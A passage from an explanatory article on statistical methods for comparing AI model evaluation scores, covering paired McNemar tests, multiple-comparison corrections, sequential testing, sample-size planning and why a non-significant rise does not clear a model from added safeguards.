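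A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single items, raised coverage to 85 percent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers this method and also uses it to keep repeated answers to one question together. But on a set of 40 programming tasks from only two code repositories, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time, and with one repository they never contained it, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary interval to match, which brought coverage back to between 93 and 98 percent across the mathematics tests with few templates. A developer could similarly estimate ρ from item-level results for earlier pairs of models, although ρ can differ a great deal from one pair to another.

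Kotawala found such differences on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating subjects as clusters changed little for most neighbouring pairs in a top-ten ranking. But one model led the next by 6.6 points largely because of particular subjects, and clustering multiplied the variance of that difference by 31.5.

Whether subjects should count as clusters is debatable. If every version of a test would cover the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, differences between subjects do not add chance error. In Qiu's study of a mathematics test, ordinary intervals were much too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between samples, but covered the true score 99 percent of the time when the mix was fixed. The sensible unit for clustering is whatever the test's writers would choose afresh for a new version, such as the passage, protocol or template. Subjects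 count as clusters if the developer wants to generalise to subjects outside the test.

### Detecting that a model has got worse

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used paired tests to check whether a compressed language model still performs as well as the original. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing their numbers with fewer bits.

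They use a one-sided exact McNemar test. They count the items that only the original model gets right and the items that only the compressed model gets right. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each of these items, would land heads at least as many times as there are items that only the original gets right. Because only a drop matters, they use one tail of the distribution, which gives half the p-value of a two-sided test whenever the score has fallen.

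The researchers tested versions of several open models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. Some versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in ways that in theory should not affect its answers, such as being run again or on different hardware. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of their item scores still flipped between right and wrong, but about equally in both directions, and the test flagged none of these versions.

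After its working memory was compressed to 8 bits, the model got 1,241 items wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 1,042 right that it had previously missed. Its score fell by 0.8 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. An unpaired one-sided test of the same scores would give a p-value of about 0.04. Another compressed version flipped nearly as many items, so the number of flips alone would not have distinguished the two versions. But it lost 1,095 items and gained 1,106, so there was no sign that it was worse than the original.

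The smallest overall drop detected by pooling all the items was 0.3 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same compression of its working memory. Compression changed 453 of the model's 20,282 answers from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, so about 4.2 percent of items flipped. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, but the result is borderline because a two-sided test gives 0.05.

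Kübler and colleagues ran two other tests on each model. One looks for the largest drop on any single benchmark, and the other, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from all the benchmarks. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15 percent, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and the 0.3-point drop would not meet that threshold.

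### From detecting a drop to detecting a rise

The same method can detect a rise if the evaluator counts gains where Kübler and colleagues count losses. Under the null hypothesis that the two models are equally capable, a disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss. In the 400-item example, the one-sided exact p-value for a rise is 0.078. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which tests a way for language models to exchange information without text, uses the test to look for a rise. One version of its method scored significantly higher than an earlier method on 1,150 science questions, by 3.7 points, but its 1.0-point lead on another benchmark of 500 questions was not significant.

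The three ways Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks also apply here. Pooling gives every item equal weight, so a large general test can outweigh a small one on virology. In their simulations, pooling detected changes best when every benchmark changed a little. The test for the largest single change did best when only one benchmark changed, so it would suit a developer worried about a jump in one dangerous skill.

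A difference of 0.3 points is harder to detect between a new model and its predecessor. A compressed model is nearly a copy of the original, whereas a new model disagrees with its predecessor much more often, and tests of dangerous abilities seldom have 20,000 items. Under the null hypothesis, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of items. This was √(0.042/20,282), or 0.14 points, for the 70-billion-parameter model. In the 400-item example it is √(0.15/400), or 1.9 points, which is more than 13 times as large.

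To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip, which they identify by running the original model ten times and noting which items it always gets right or always gets wrong. This removed almost half of MMLU-Pro while keeping between 86 and 89 percent of the flips in two compressed models. But a test for a rise in score should keep the items that the original model always gets wrong, because a more capable candidate has the most room to improve on them.

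## What a p-value cutoff decides and how it can mislead

In the 400-item example, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.12, so a developer with a cutoff of 0.05 would not reject the hypothesis that the two models are equally capable. When two models are equally capable, a developer using this cutoff will wrongly report a difference about 5 percent of the time, if the test's assumptions hold.

A rejection therefore means that data this extreme would be unusual if the models were equally capable. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, says that a small p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. For example, a developer who ignored clusters of related items could get a small p-value even when the two models are equally capable.

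### Three misreadings

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean there is a 3 percent chance that they are, though many people read it that way. That chance also depends on how common real differences are. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 comparisons with a cutoff of 0.05, 200 of them involve a real difference, and the test has 50 percent power. The test will flag about 100 of the real differences and 40 of the 800 equal pairs, so about 29 percent of the significant results are false alarms. If only 50 of the comparisons involved a real difference, about 66 percent of the significant results would be false alarms.

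Another mistake is to read a significant difference as a large one. Here are two invented comparisons in which the models disagree on about 15 percent of the items:

| Items | Only candidate right | Only reference right | Difference, in points | Exact two-sided p-value | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7,650 | 7,350 | +0.3 | 0.015 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| 50 | 6 | 2 | +8.0 | 0.29 | −3 to +19 |

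A developer who looked only at the p-values would worry about the model with the 0.3-point difference, which is statistically significant but probably too small to matter for safeguards. They would overlook the model with the 8-point difference because that result is not significant, even though the true rise could be as large as 19 points.

The 0.05 cutoff also has no special standing. Wasserstein and Lazar quote the statistician George Cobb, who said that colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and that they use it because colleges taught it to them. In the 400-item example, if two items that only the reference got right had instead been items that only the candidate got right, the p-value would fall from 0.12 to 0.04, although the difference in scores would grow only from 3 to 4 points.

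A result right at the cutoff is weaker evidence than "one in twenty" suggests. Such a result is only about seven times as likely under even the best-fitting true difference as under the null hypothesis. If the true difference equaled the observed one, a repeat of the test with the same number of new items would be significant only half the time.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test, which checks only for a rise in score, suits decisions about added safeguards because a lower score would not call for more of them. With 400 items and disagreement on 15 percent of them, the difference must be about 3.8 points to be significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test, and 3.2 in a one-sided test. If the true rise were 5 points, the one-sided test would detect it 83 percent of the time and the two-sided test 73 percent.

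In its guidance on clinical trials, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, prefers that one-sided tests use half the usual two-sided error rate, 0.025 instead of 0.05, which cancels the power gained by testing in one direction. That caution suits drug trials, but in a test for increased danger it would make a real increase harder to detect, so a developer has good reason to keep the one-sided level at 0.05 or even raise it.

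The FDA also wants researchers to justify a one-sided test before they see the data. In safeguard decisions, the temptation is instead to switch from a one-sided test to a two-sided one, which doubles the p-value. A developer who got 0.04 and hoped to avoid new safeguards could report 0.08.

### Many benchmarks at once

If a developer tests a candidate on 20 independent benchmarks and there is no real difference on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The chance is usually lower when the results are positively correlated, as they often are when benchmarks test related skills. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm in a group of tests the family-wise error rate.

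The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5 percent by dividing the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 benchmarks. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff.

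The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/20, finds the largest k that passes, and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are as follows and the rest are above 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
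|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two (0.05/19 is slightly above 0.0026) and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

In practice, Bonferroni and Holm often agree. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing language models for bias, compared the corrections on datasets with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni, while Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects but raised many more false alarms. But in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on evaluations that use language models, one candidate option passed under Holm and failed under Bonferroni.

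Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which gaps in a public ranking count as significant. *evalci* reanalyses nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and their uncorrected p-values were between about 0.02 and 0.03. The reanalysis used unpaired tests because item-level results were not public, so a paired test might still find significant differences between these models.

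### Why a correction can hide danger

These corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, which also makes real rises easier to miss. Suppose the candidate has improved on one of the 20 benchmarks, and a two-sided test at 0.05 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With the Bonferroni correction, that chance drops to 41 percent. For a set of 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that restoring the lost power would take about 2.1 times as many items. A developer could make a dangerous rise harder to detect by adding irrelevant benchmarks to the set, because each one lowers the cutoff for the others.

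Medicine treats claims of benefit and warnings of harm differently when a study involves many tests. The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) requires control of false positives when a company could pick the most favourable of several results to support a claim about a drug. But when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks, it calls correcting for the number of tests "counterproductive for considerations of safety". Such a flag is a reason to look further, and how seriously to take it depends on what is already known about the drug.

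AI developers could do something similar by testing every benchmark at 0.05 without a correction and then retesting the flagged ones on fresh items. An equal model would fail both tests on a given benchmark at most 0.25 percent of the time, so the family-wise error rate over 20 independent benchmarks would be about 5 percent, the same as with Bonferroni. The real rise in the example would pass both tests 64 percent of the time instead of 41, or more often if the second test had more items. This depends on having fresh items, which are scarce for dangerous abilities. (A criterion that instead makes the developer demonstrate safety on every benchmark needs no correction for false clearance.)

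### Testing again and again

Developers also test checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and they may look at results while a test is still running. Each look is another chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the false-alarm rates for a researcher who tests accumulating data at the 5 percent level and stops at the first significant result. The rate is 8 percent with two looks, 14 percent with five, 25 percent with 20, and 37 percent with 100. Twenty looks raise the rate less than testing 20 independent benchmarks would, because each look reuses most of the data from the one before.

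The same problem affects AI leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of the simulations.

One solution is to plan a fixed number of looks and use a stricter cutoff at each. With five evenly spaced looks, a cutoff of about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Anytime-valid methods let the evaluator check after every item and stop at any point. Khosravi and Huo explain their method with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on each item that the candidate will outscore the reference. If the candidate is no better, the gambler's money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever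 reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare a rise once the gambler has 20 units, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

In the 400-item example, the candidate won 36 disagreements and lost 24. A gambler who bet a fifth of their money on the candidate each time would finish with 1.2³⁶ × 0.8²⁴, or about 3.3 units, well short of 20.

Kotawala found that, on a 12,032-item benchmark, checking results continuously so that testing could stop at any time required about 2.15 times as many items as a single planned test with the same power. Khosravi and Huo found little loss of power when they looked at the results only once, halfway through or later. Stopping early saves the most items when one model is clearly better. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, comparing two models that are close may still require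 almost the full set of items, and a comparison with a reference model is often close.

Evaluators can also stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when the interval around a score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trial settings, it would have skipped 57 to 97 percent of the planned attempts without changing any score by more than 2.2 points on a 100-point scale. Below a success rate of 1 percent, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues longer. This is a useful precaution for dangerous tasks because it gives rare successes more chance to appear.

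Anytime-valid methods do not fully solve the problem of testing successive checkpoints. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee covers adding items for a fixed set of models, but each checkpoint is a new model. A developer who doesn't know how many checkpoints there will be could allot half of the 5 percent to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 5 percent. But this sets the strictest cutoffs for the latest checkpoints, which are usually the most capable. Accepting more false alarms and retesting seems better for monitoring danger during training.

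### Reporting only some of the results

A developer who wants to show progress might report a new model's best run. On the earlier benchmark of 400 items, the run-to-run standard error was 1.41 points, so the best of ten runs would average about 2.2 points above the model's long-run score on those items. A safety comparison would be misleading if it set the reference model's best of ten runs against an ordinary run of the candidate, because the candidate would look about 2.2 points weaker than it is.

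Repeating a test until it gives a reassuring result has a similar effect. Suppose a candidate has a real rise that each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting. If the developer runs five independent tests, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will miss the rise, and the developer could report only that one. The developer could also choose which benchmarks to report. Two equally capable models tested on 20 benchmarks would each score higher on about ten, and a report could include only those on which the candidate scored lower.

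Wasserstein and Lazar write that selective reporting makes the reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable", and ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, how they decided what data to collect, and every analysis and p-value. To guard against changes to the plan, the FDA's guidance treats only analyses specified in advance as confirmatory and requires researchers to record when they finalised the plan. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a dated list of benchmarks, runs and tests before evaluating the candidate model.

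### What benchmark papers report

Many benchmark papers give no measure of uncertainty. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover reports that companies published outside these conferences, and practice may have changed since 2024. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, the figure doesn't mean that all the reported differences are noise, and a large gap on a long benchmark may be convincing without a test.

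Even when developers show uncertainty, their charts can mislead. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that many AI companies draw error bars of one standard error on each side of a score. These bars are only about 68 percent confidence intervals, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain the true score. Arawjo recommends clearly labelled 95 percent intervals, which are about twice as wide. If two independent scores have equally long bars that just touch, the p-value for their difference is about 0.16 when the bars show one standard error and 0.006 when they show 95 percent intervals.

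Arawjo also gives an example of an unclear label. Anthropic described its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without giving a confidence level. Resampling only within problems would capture variation between runs but not between problems.

Even 95 percent error bars on separate scores are a poor guide to the difference between two models that answered the same items. If the scores have a correlation of 0.67, as in the 400-item example, one-standard-error bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, compared with 0.16 if the scores were uncorrelated. For a decision about safeguards, the most useful chart would show the paired difference with its 95 percent interval and mark the margin.

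### Whether to replace the cutoff

Wasserstein and Lazar advise against basing a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Their alternatives include confidence intervals and Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the true difference exceeds a given size. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible difference was before the test, and updates it with the data.

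In the 400-item example, a prior that treats all differences as equally plausible gives a 94 percent probability that the candidate is better and a 15 percent probability that it is better by more than 5 points. These figures are more useful to a decision-maker than "p = 0.12", but they depend on the prior. If the developer instead assumes beforehand that the true difference is probably small, using a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability of a rise of more than 5 points falls below 1 percent. A developer who could choose the prior after the test could therefore often get the result it wanted.

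Statisticians disagree about how much to blame p-values. Yoav Benjamini, who co-invented the false-discovery correction, titled his comment on the American Statistical Association's statement "It's not the p-values' fault". A fixed error rate has advantages when the developer running the test has a stake in the result, because outsiders can check whether the developer followed the rule.

A release decision needs a cutoff in any case, since the developer must either add a safeguard or leave it out. Wasserstein and Lazar accept that practical decisions are often yes-or-no. Replacing the p-value with the probability of a harmful rise still requires a cutoff, but the developer can derive it from how bad each error would be. If wrongly omitting safeguards is nine times as bad as adding them needlessly, the developer should add them whenever that probability is above 10 percent. With a margin of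 5 points, the 400-item result would then lead the developer to add safeguards under the flat prior but not under the sceptical one. The developer would have to fix the prior, the margin and the ratio between the two errors before the test, just as they would a p-value cutoff.

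## Sample size and the smallest difference a test can detect

In the 400-item example, the candidate scored 3 points above the reference, and the test could not distinguish this rise from chance. Before running either model, the developer could have calculated how large a rise a benchmark of that size can reliably detect, and how many items it would take to detect a smaller one.

### The sample-size formula

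Let V be the variance of the paired difference on a single item. The average difference over n independent items has a standard error of √(V/n). A rise is statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level when the observed average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

If the true difference is δ, the observed differences scatter around δ, and 80 percent of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For the test to have 80 percent power, that point must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

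δ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

Solving for n gives the number of items needed to detect a difference of δ:

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

Statisticians call δ the minimum detectable effect. The test sometimes detects smaller differences too, but less than 80 percent of the time.

In the 400-item example, V is 0.149, so the smallest detectable difference is 5.4 points. If the true rise were 3 points, the test would detect it only 34 percent of the time. Detecting 3 points with 80 percent power takes about 1,300 items. Detecting 1 point takes about 11,700, because a difference one-third as large requires nine times as many items. An unpaired test would need nearly 4,000 items per model to detect 3 points.

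The usual combination of 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power accepts four times as many misses as false alarms. A developer worried about missing safeguards could choose differently:

| Test at the 0.05 level | Power | Smallest detectable difference with 400 items, in points | Items needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 80% | 5.4 | 1,300 |
| Two-sided | 95% | 7.0 | 2,150 |
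| One-sided | 80% | 4.8 | 1,020 |
| One-sided | 95% | 6.4 | 1,790 |

### Estimating the variance in advance

The developer has to estimate V before the test. For items scored right or wrong, V equals the share of items on which exactly one model is right, minus δ², so V cannot exceed that share. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used this upper limit to plan its experiments.

Comparing two models takes fewer test items when the models rarely disagree, however hard the items are. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated how many items it takes to show that a compressed model scores within 2 points of the original. The answer was 2,164 items on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 749 on the harder science test GPQA, because the typical disagreement rate was 14.0 percent on MMLU and 4.8 percent on GPQA. A new model and its predecessor are likely to disagree more often than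 a compressed model and its original.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) suggests estimating the disagreement rate from a separate set of practice items or from earlier pairs of models. The paper applies the second method to GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. On one test with 1,821 items, the smallest detectable improvement over the best model was about 1.0 point, while researchers had claimed improvements averaging 0.6 points.

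A test needs more items when they come in groups, because clustering increases the variance. With clusters of five items and a correlation of 0.1 between the paired differences within a cluster, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,820 items instead of 1,300. Qiu tested whether earlier results can predict this kind of loss of precision for a single model's score. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the public results of ten earlier systems predicted the effect of drawing tasks from fewer code repositories to within 3 percent for a typical new system, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

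The difference δ should be the smallest rise in score that would matter for the decision about safeguards. Some researchers instead calculate power after the test, using the difference they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this, and power calculated this way gives no information beyond the p-value.

### Where extra runs stop helping

Having each model answer every item more times reduces the within-item part of V but not the variance of the true difference across items.

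Miller gives an example with 198 items, in which each model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Running each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller takes the variance of the true difference to be 1/9, but a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which changes these figures to about 12.9 and 6.8 points. With the corrected variance, ten runs per item help as much as increasing the benchmark from 198 items to about 700 and running each once. Unlimited runs would help only as much as increasing it to 990 items, and differences below 5.7 points would still be hard to detect.

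In the 400-item example, if each model has a within-item variance of 0.05, the figures are:

| Runs of each model | Smallest detectable difference with 400 items, in points | Items needed to detect 3 points | Answers needed from each model to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 860 | 1,730 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 600 | 3,010 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 520 | 5,150 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | 430 | Unlimited |

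A set of 400 items is too small to detect a 3-point difference, no matter how many times the model answers each item. Repeated runs reduce the number of items needed but require many more answers in total. This can be worthwhile when experts charge a lot to write items and running the model is cheap.

A common mistake is to plan around the total number of answers as if they were all independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 programming tasks, each repeated 13 times. The original calculation counted pairs of results, not tasks. Because results on the same task were correlated, the 468 pairs for each model were equivalent to about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome measured.

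### How many runs an agent needs

Bjarnason and colleagues collected their 60,000 agent attempts to measure run-to-run variation. They tested three open models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run commands) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified.

The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points given earlier is the gap between the best and worst of a combination's ten runs. One combination scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Small differences early in an attempt could change its outcome. In two attempts at one task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other. Only the attempt that searched the directory succeeded.

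To find the number of runs needed, they used the formula

runs per agent = 2 × (2.80 × σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The factor of 2 is there because both agents' scores vary. With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent at 80 percent power and 15 at 95 percent. Detecting a 1-point gain at 80 percent power takes 36.

These numbers apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because σ excludes variation between tasks. Nine runs may be far too few for generalized accuracy. If the variance of the true difference across tasks were 0.049, as in the 400-item example, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks could not reliably detect a rise smaller than 2.8 points.

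### What repetition costs

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports what it would have cost to make its experiment more precise. AI models each wrote a harness, the software that organises a model's work, and then revised it twice. The harnesses were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The study followed 27 harnesses through both revisions and tested all 81 versions once on 25 games, at a cost of about $16,130.

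On the 20 games that the models had not used for feedback, the two revisions raised the score by an average of 2.8 points out of 100, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +7.4. The study could reliably detect an average change only if it was about 6.5 points or larger. When the researchers tested one unchanged harness ten times, its score ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

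Testing every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. If all the harnesses varied as much between runs as that one, even unlimited repeats would only have reduced the smallest detectable change from about 6.5 to 5.9 points. By following 126 harnesses instead of 27, the study could have detected a 3-point change for about $85,000 in total.

The argument against repeated runs depends on a standard deviation measured on one harness. If that standard deviation were 8 points instead of 4, unlimited repeats would bring the smallest detectable change down to about 2.1 points. A small pilot of the kind Zhou and colleagues recommend would show which case applies before a developer runs everything ten times.

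### Why tests of dangerous abilities are often small

More items are usually better, but good ones are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts labelled by law students and checked by lawyers, which cost an estimated $2 million. More than 60 mathematicians helped produce the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath. Questions about weapons need even scarcer specialists, and a developer cannot safely ask the public to write or check them.

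Testing agents adds another difficulty because each task needs a working environment. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a safety-testing exercise whose organisers struggled to find suitable public tasks, so they adapted existing ones and wrote some of the tools from scratch. The exercise used 156 tasks for each combination of model and language. A difference of 2 percentage points in the pass rate equalled about three tasks, and the organisers gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact scores.

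Detecting a difference takes an especially large sample when successes are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives an unsafe answer to 1 percent of prompts and another that does so half as often. Existing test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts had only a 15 to 59 percent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 percent chance required about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. The calculation is the same for a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent, so a developer could easily miss a doubling in a model's success rate on a dangerous task. Showing that a single model's rate is below some limit takes fewer prompts, and some of the same suites were large enough for that.

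### Intervals for small benchmarks

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation can be poor on a small benchmark. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10 percent on a test with 20 tasks. It will fail all 20 about 12 percent of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Mostly for this reason, the 95 percent interval contains the true rate only 88 percent of the time.

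Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, drawing the models' true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1. The 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95 percent of the time, because resampling a small set of results adds no information.

They consider three alternatives for a single score:

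- The Wilson interval contains every success rate that a normal-approximation test would not reject, using the standard error that each rate implies.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.
- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible. After S successes in N attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its middle 95 percent is the interval.

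If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, all three methods give an upper end of about 7 percent for the interval for its success rate, while the normal approximation gives zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for most purposes.

For two models tested on the same items, they propose a Bayesian method that estimates each model's success rate and the correlation between the models' answers. When the benchmark was small, every non-Bayesian interval they tried for this comparison contained the true difference too rarely. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true accuracies come from the same distribution that the methods assume. When they drew the accuracies from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation.

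The sample-size formula uses the same approximation, so it can also fail. For a 50-item benchmark on which the models disagree about 15 percent of the time, it gives a smallest detectable difference of about 15 points, which means the candidate would have to win every disagreement. Even then, the exact McNemar test would have only 78 percent power, because it needs at least six disagreements to reach significance. The mid-p version needs five, which raises the power to 89 percent.

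Card and colleagues recommend simulation for such cases. The developer assumes a true difference and a disagreement rate, simulates thousands of sets of results, applies the planned test to each, and counts how often the test detects the difference.

### Why small tests exaggerate the differences they find

In the 400-item example, a two-sided test is significant only if the observed rise is at least 3.8 points. If the true rise is 3 points, every significant rise is therefore an overestimate, and the average is about 5.1 points, or 1.7 times the true value. Non-significant results average about 1.9 points, which understates the true rise.

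The problem is worse for smaller differences. If the true rise is 1 point, the test has only 8 percent power, and the significant differences average 4.6 points in size. About one in twelve of them has the wrong sign, so the candidate appears significantly less capable when it is more capable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme example by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin, in which power was 6 percent, significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24 percent of them had the wrong sign.

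A statistically significant result from a small study does not show that the true effect is large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calls the belief that it does the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy. Its example compares two groups of 33 people, with a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. Only estimates beyond 0.49 are significant, so any significant estimate is more than twice the size of the true effect.

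The exaggeration comes from selecting only the significant results. The observed differences across all possible tests, significant or not, average out to the true difference, so a developer who publishes every estimate with its interval avoids most of the problem.

Selection also affects a follow-up test on fresh items. If the first test showed a significant rise of 5.1 points, the developer might plan the second to detect a rise of that size, which takes about 455 items. If the true rise is 3 points, the second test would have only 38 percent power, so its result would probably not be significant, and the developer might wrongly dismiss the first result as a false alarm. The second test should have enough items to detect the smallest rise that would matter for safeguards, whatever the first result was.

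## Why a non-significant difference does not clear a model

In the 400-item example, the candidate scored 3 points above the reference and the one-sided p-value for a rise was 0.078. A developer who wanted to release the candidate without new safeguards could argue as follows:

1. The reference model is acceptable with its present safeguards.
2. The test found no significant rise from the reference to the candidate.
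3. So the candidate is no more capable than the reference.
4. A model that is no more capable than an acceptable one needs no further safeguards.
5. So the candidate needs no further safeguards.

Statement 1 relies on an earlier judgement, and statement 4 is reasonable if both models go to the same users on the same terms. The mistake is in the step from statement 2 to statement 3. A test can fail to find a rise because there is none or because it had too few items to detect one, and we cannot tell which from the p-value alone. Here the 95 percent interval reached +6.8 points, so the data do not rule out a much stronger candidate.

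The developer could weaken statement 3 to "nobody has shown that the candidate is more capable". That follows from statement 2, but statement 4 would then no longer apply, because it covers only models that are in fact no more capable.

The international standard for drug trial statistics, which the US government published in the Federal Register (1998), calls it "inappropriate" to conclude that a new drug is no worse than an old one because a test found no significant difference. For side effects, the standard adds that missing a real difference is usually a greater concern than a false alarm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide for engineers and computer scientists, also warns against using a non-significant difference to claim that a cheaper method is as accurate as an expensive one.

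### A rule that rewards small tests

Suppose a developer clears every candidate whose score is not significantly higher than the reference model's in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. If a candidate is truly 5 points better and the two models disagree on 15 percent of items, the developer will clear it about 17 percent of the time with a 400-item benchmark. The rate is 63 percent with 100 items and less than 0.1 percent with 1,600.

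Noise has the same effect. If each model's within-item variance is 0.05, as assumed earlier, running each model five times would cut the chance of clearing this candidate from 17 percent to less than 2 percent. A developer who saves money by running each model once is therefore roughly ten times as likely to clear it. Such a rule clears more models when they are tested cheaply, even if nobody intends that.

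### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. Let Δ be the true difference and M the margin. The hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: Δ ≥ M (the candidate is more capable by at least the margin)
- alternative: Δ < M (any rise is smaller than the margin)

The developer has to reject the null hypothesis to clear the candidate. In practice, this means computing a one-sided 95 percent upper bound,

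U = d̄ + 1.645 × SE

where d̄ is the observed difference and SE is the paired standard error. The developer clears the candidate only if U is below M. If the true rise equals the margin or exceeds it, this happens at most about 5 percent of the time, whatever the size of the benchmark.

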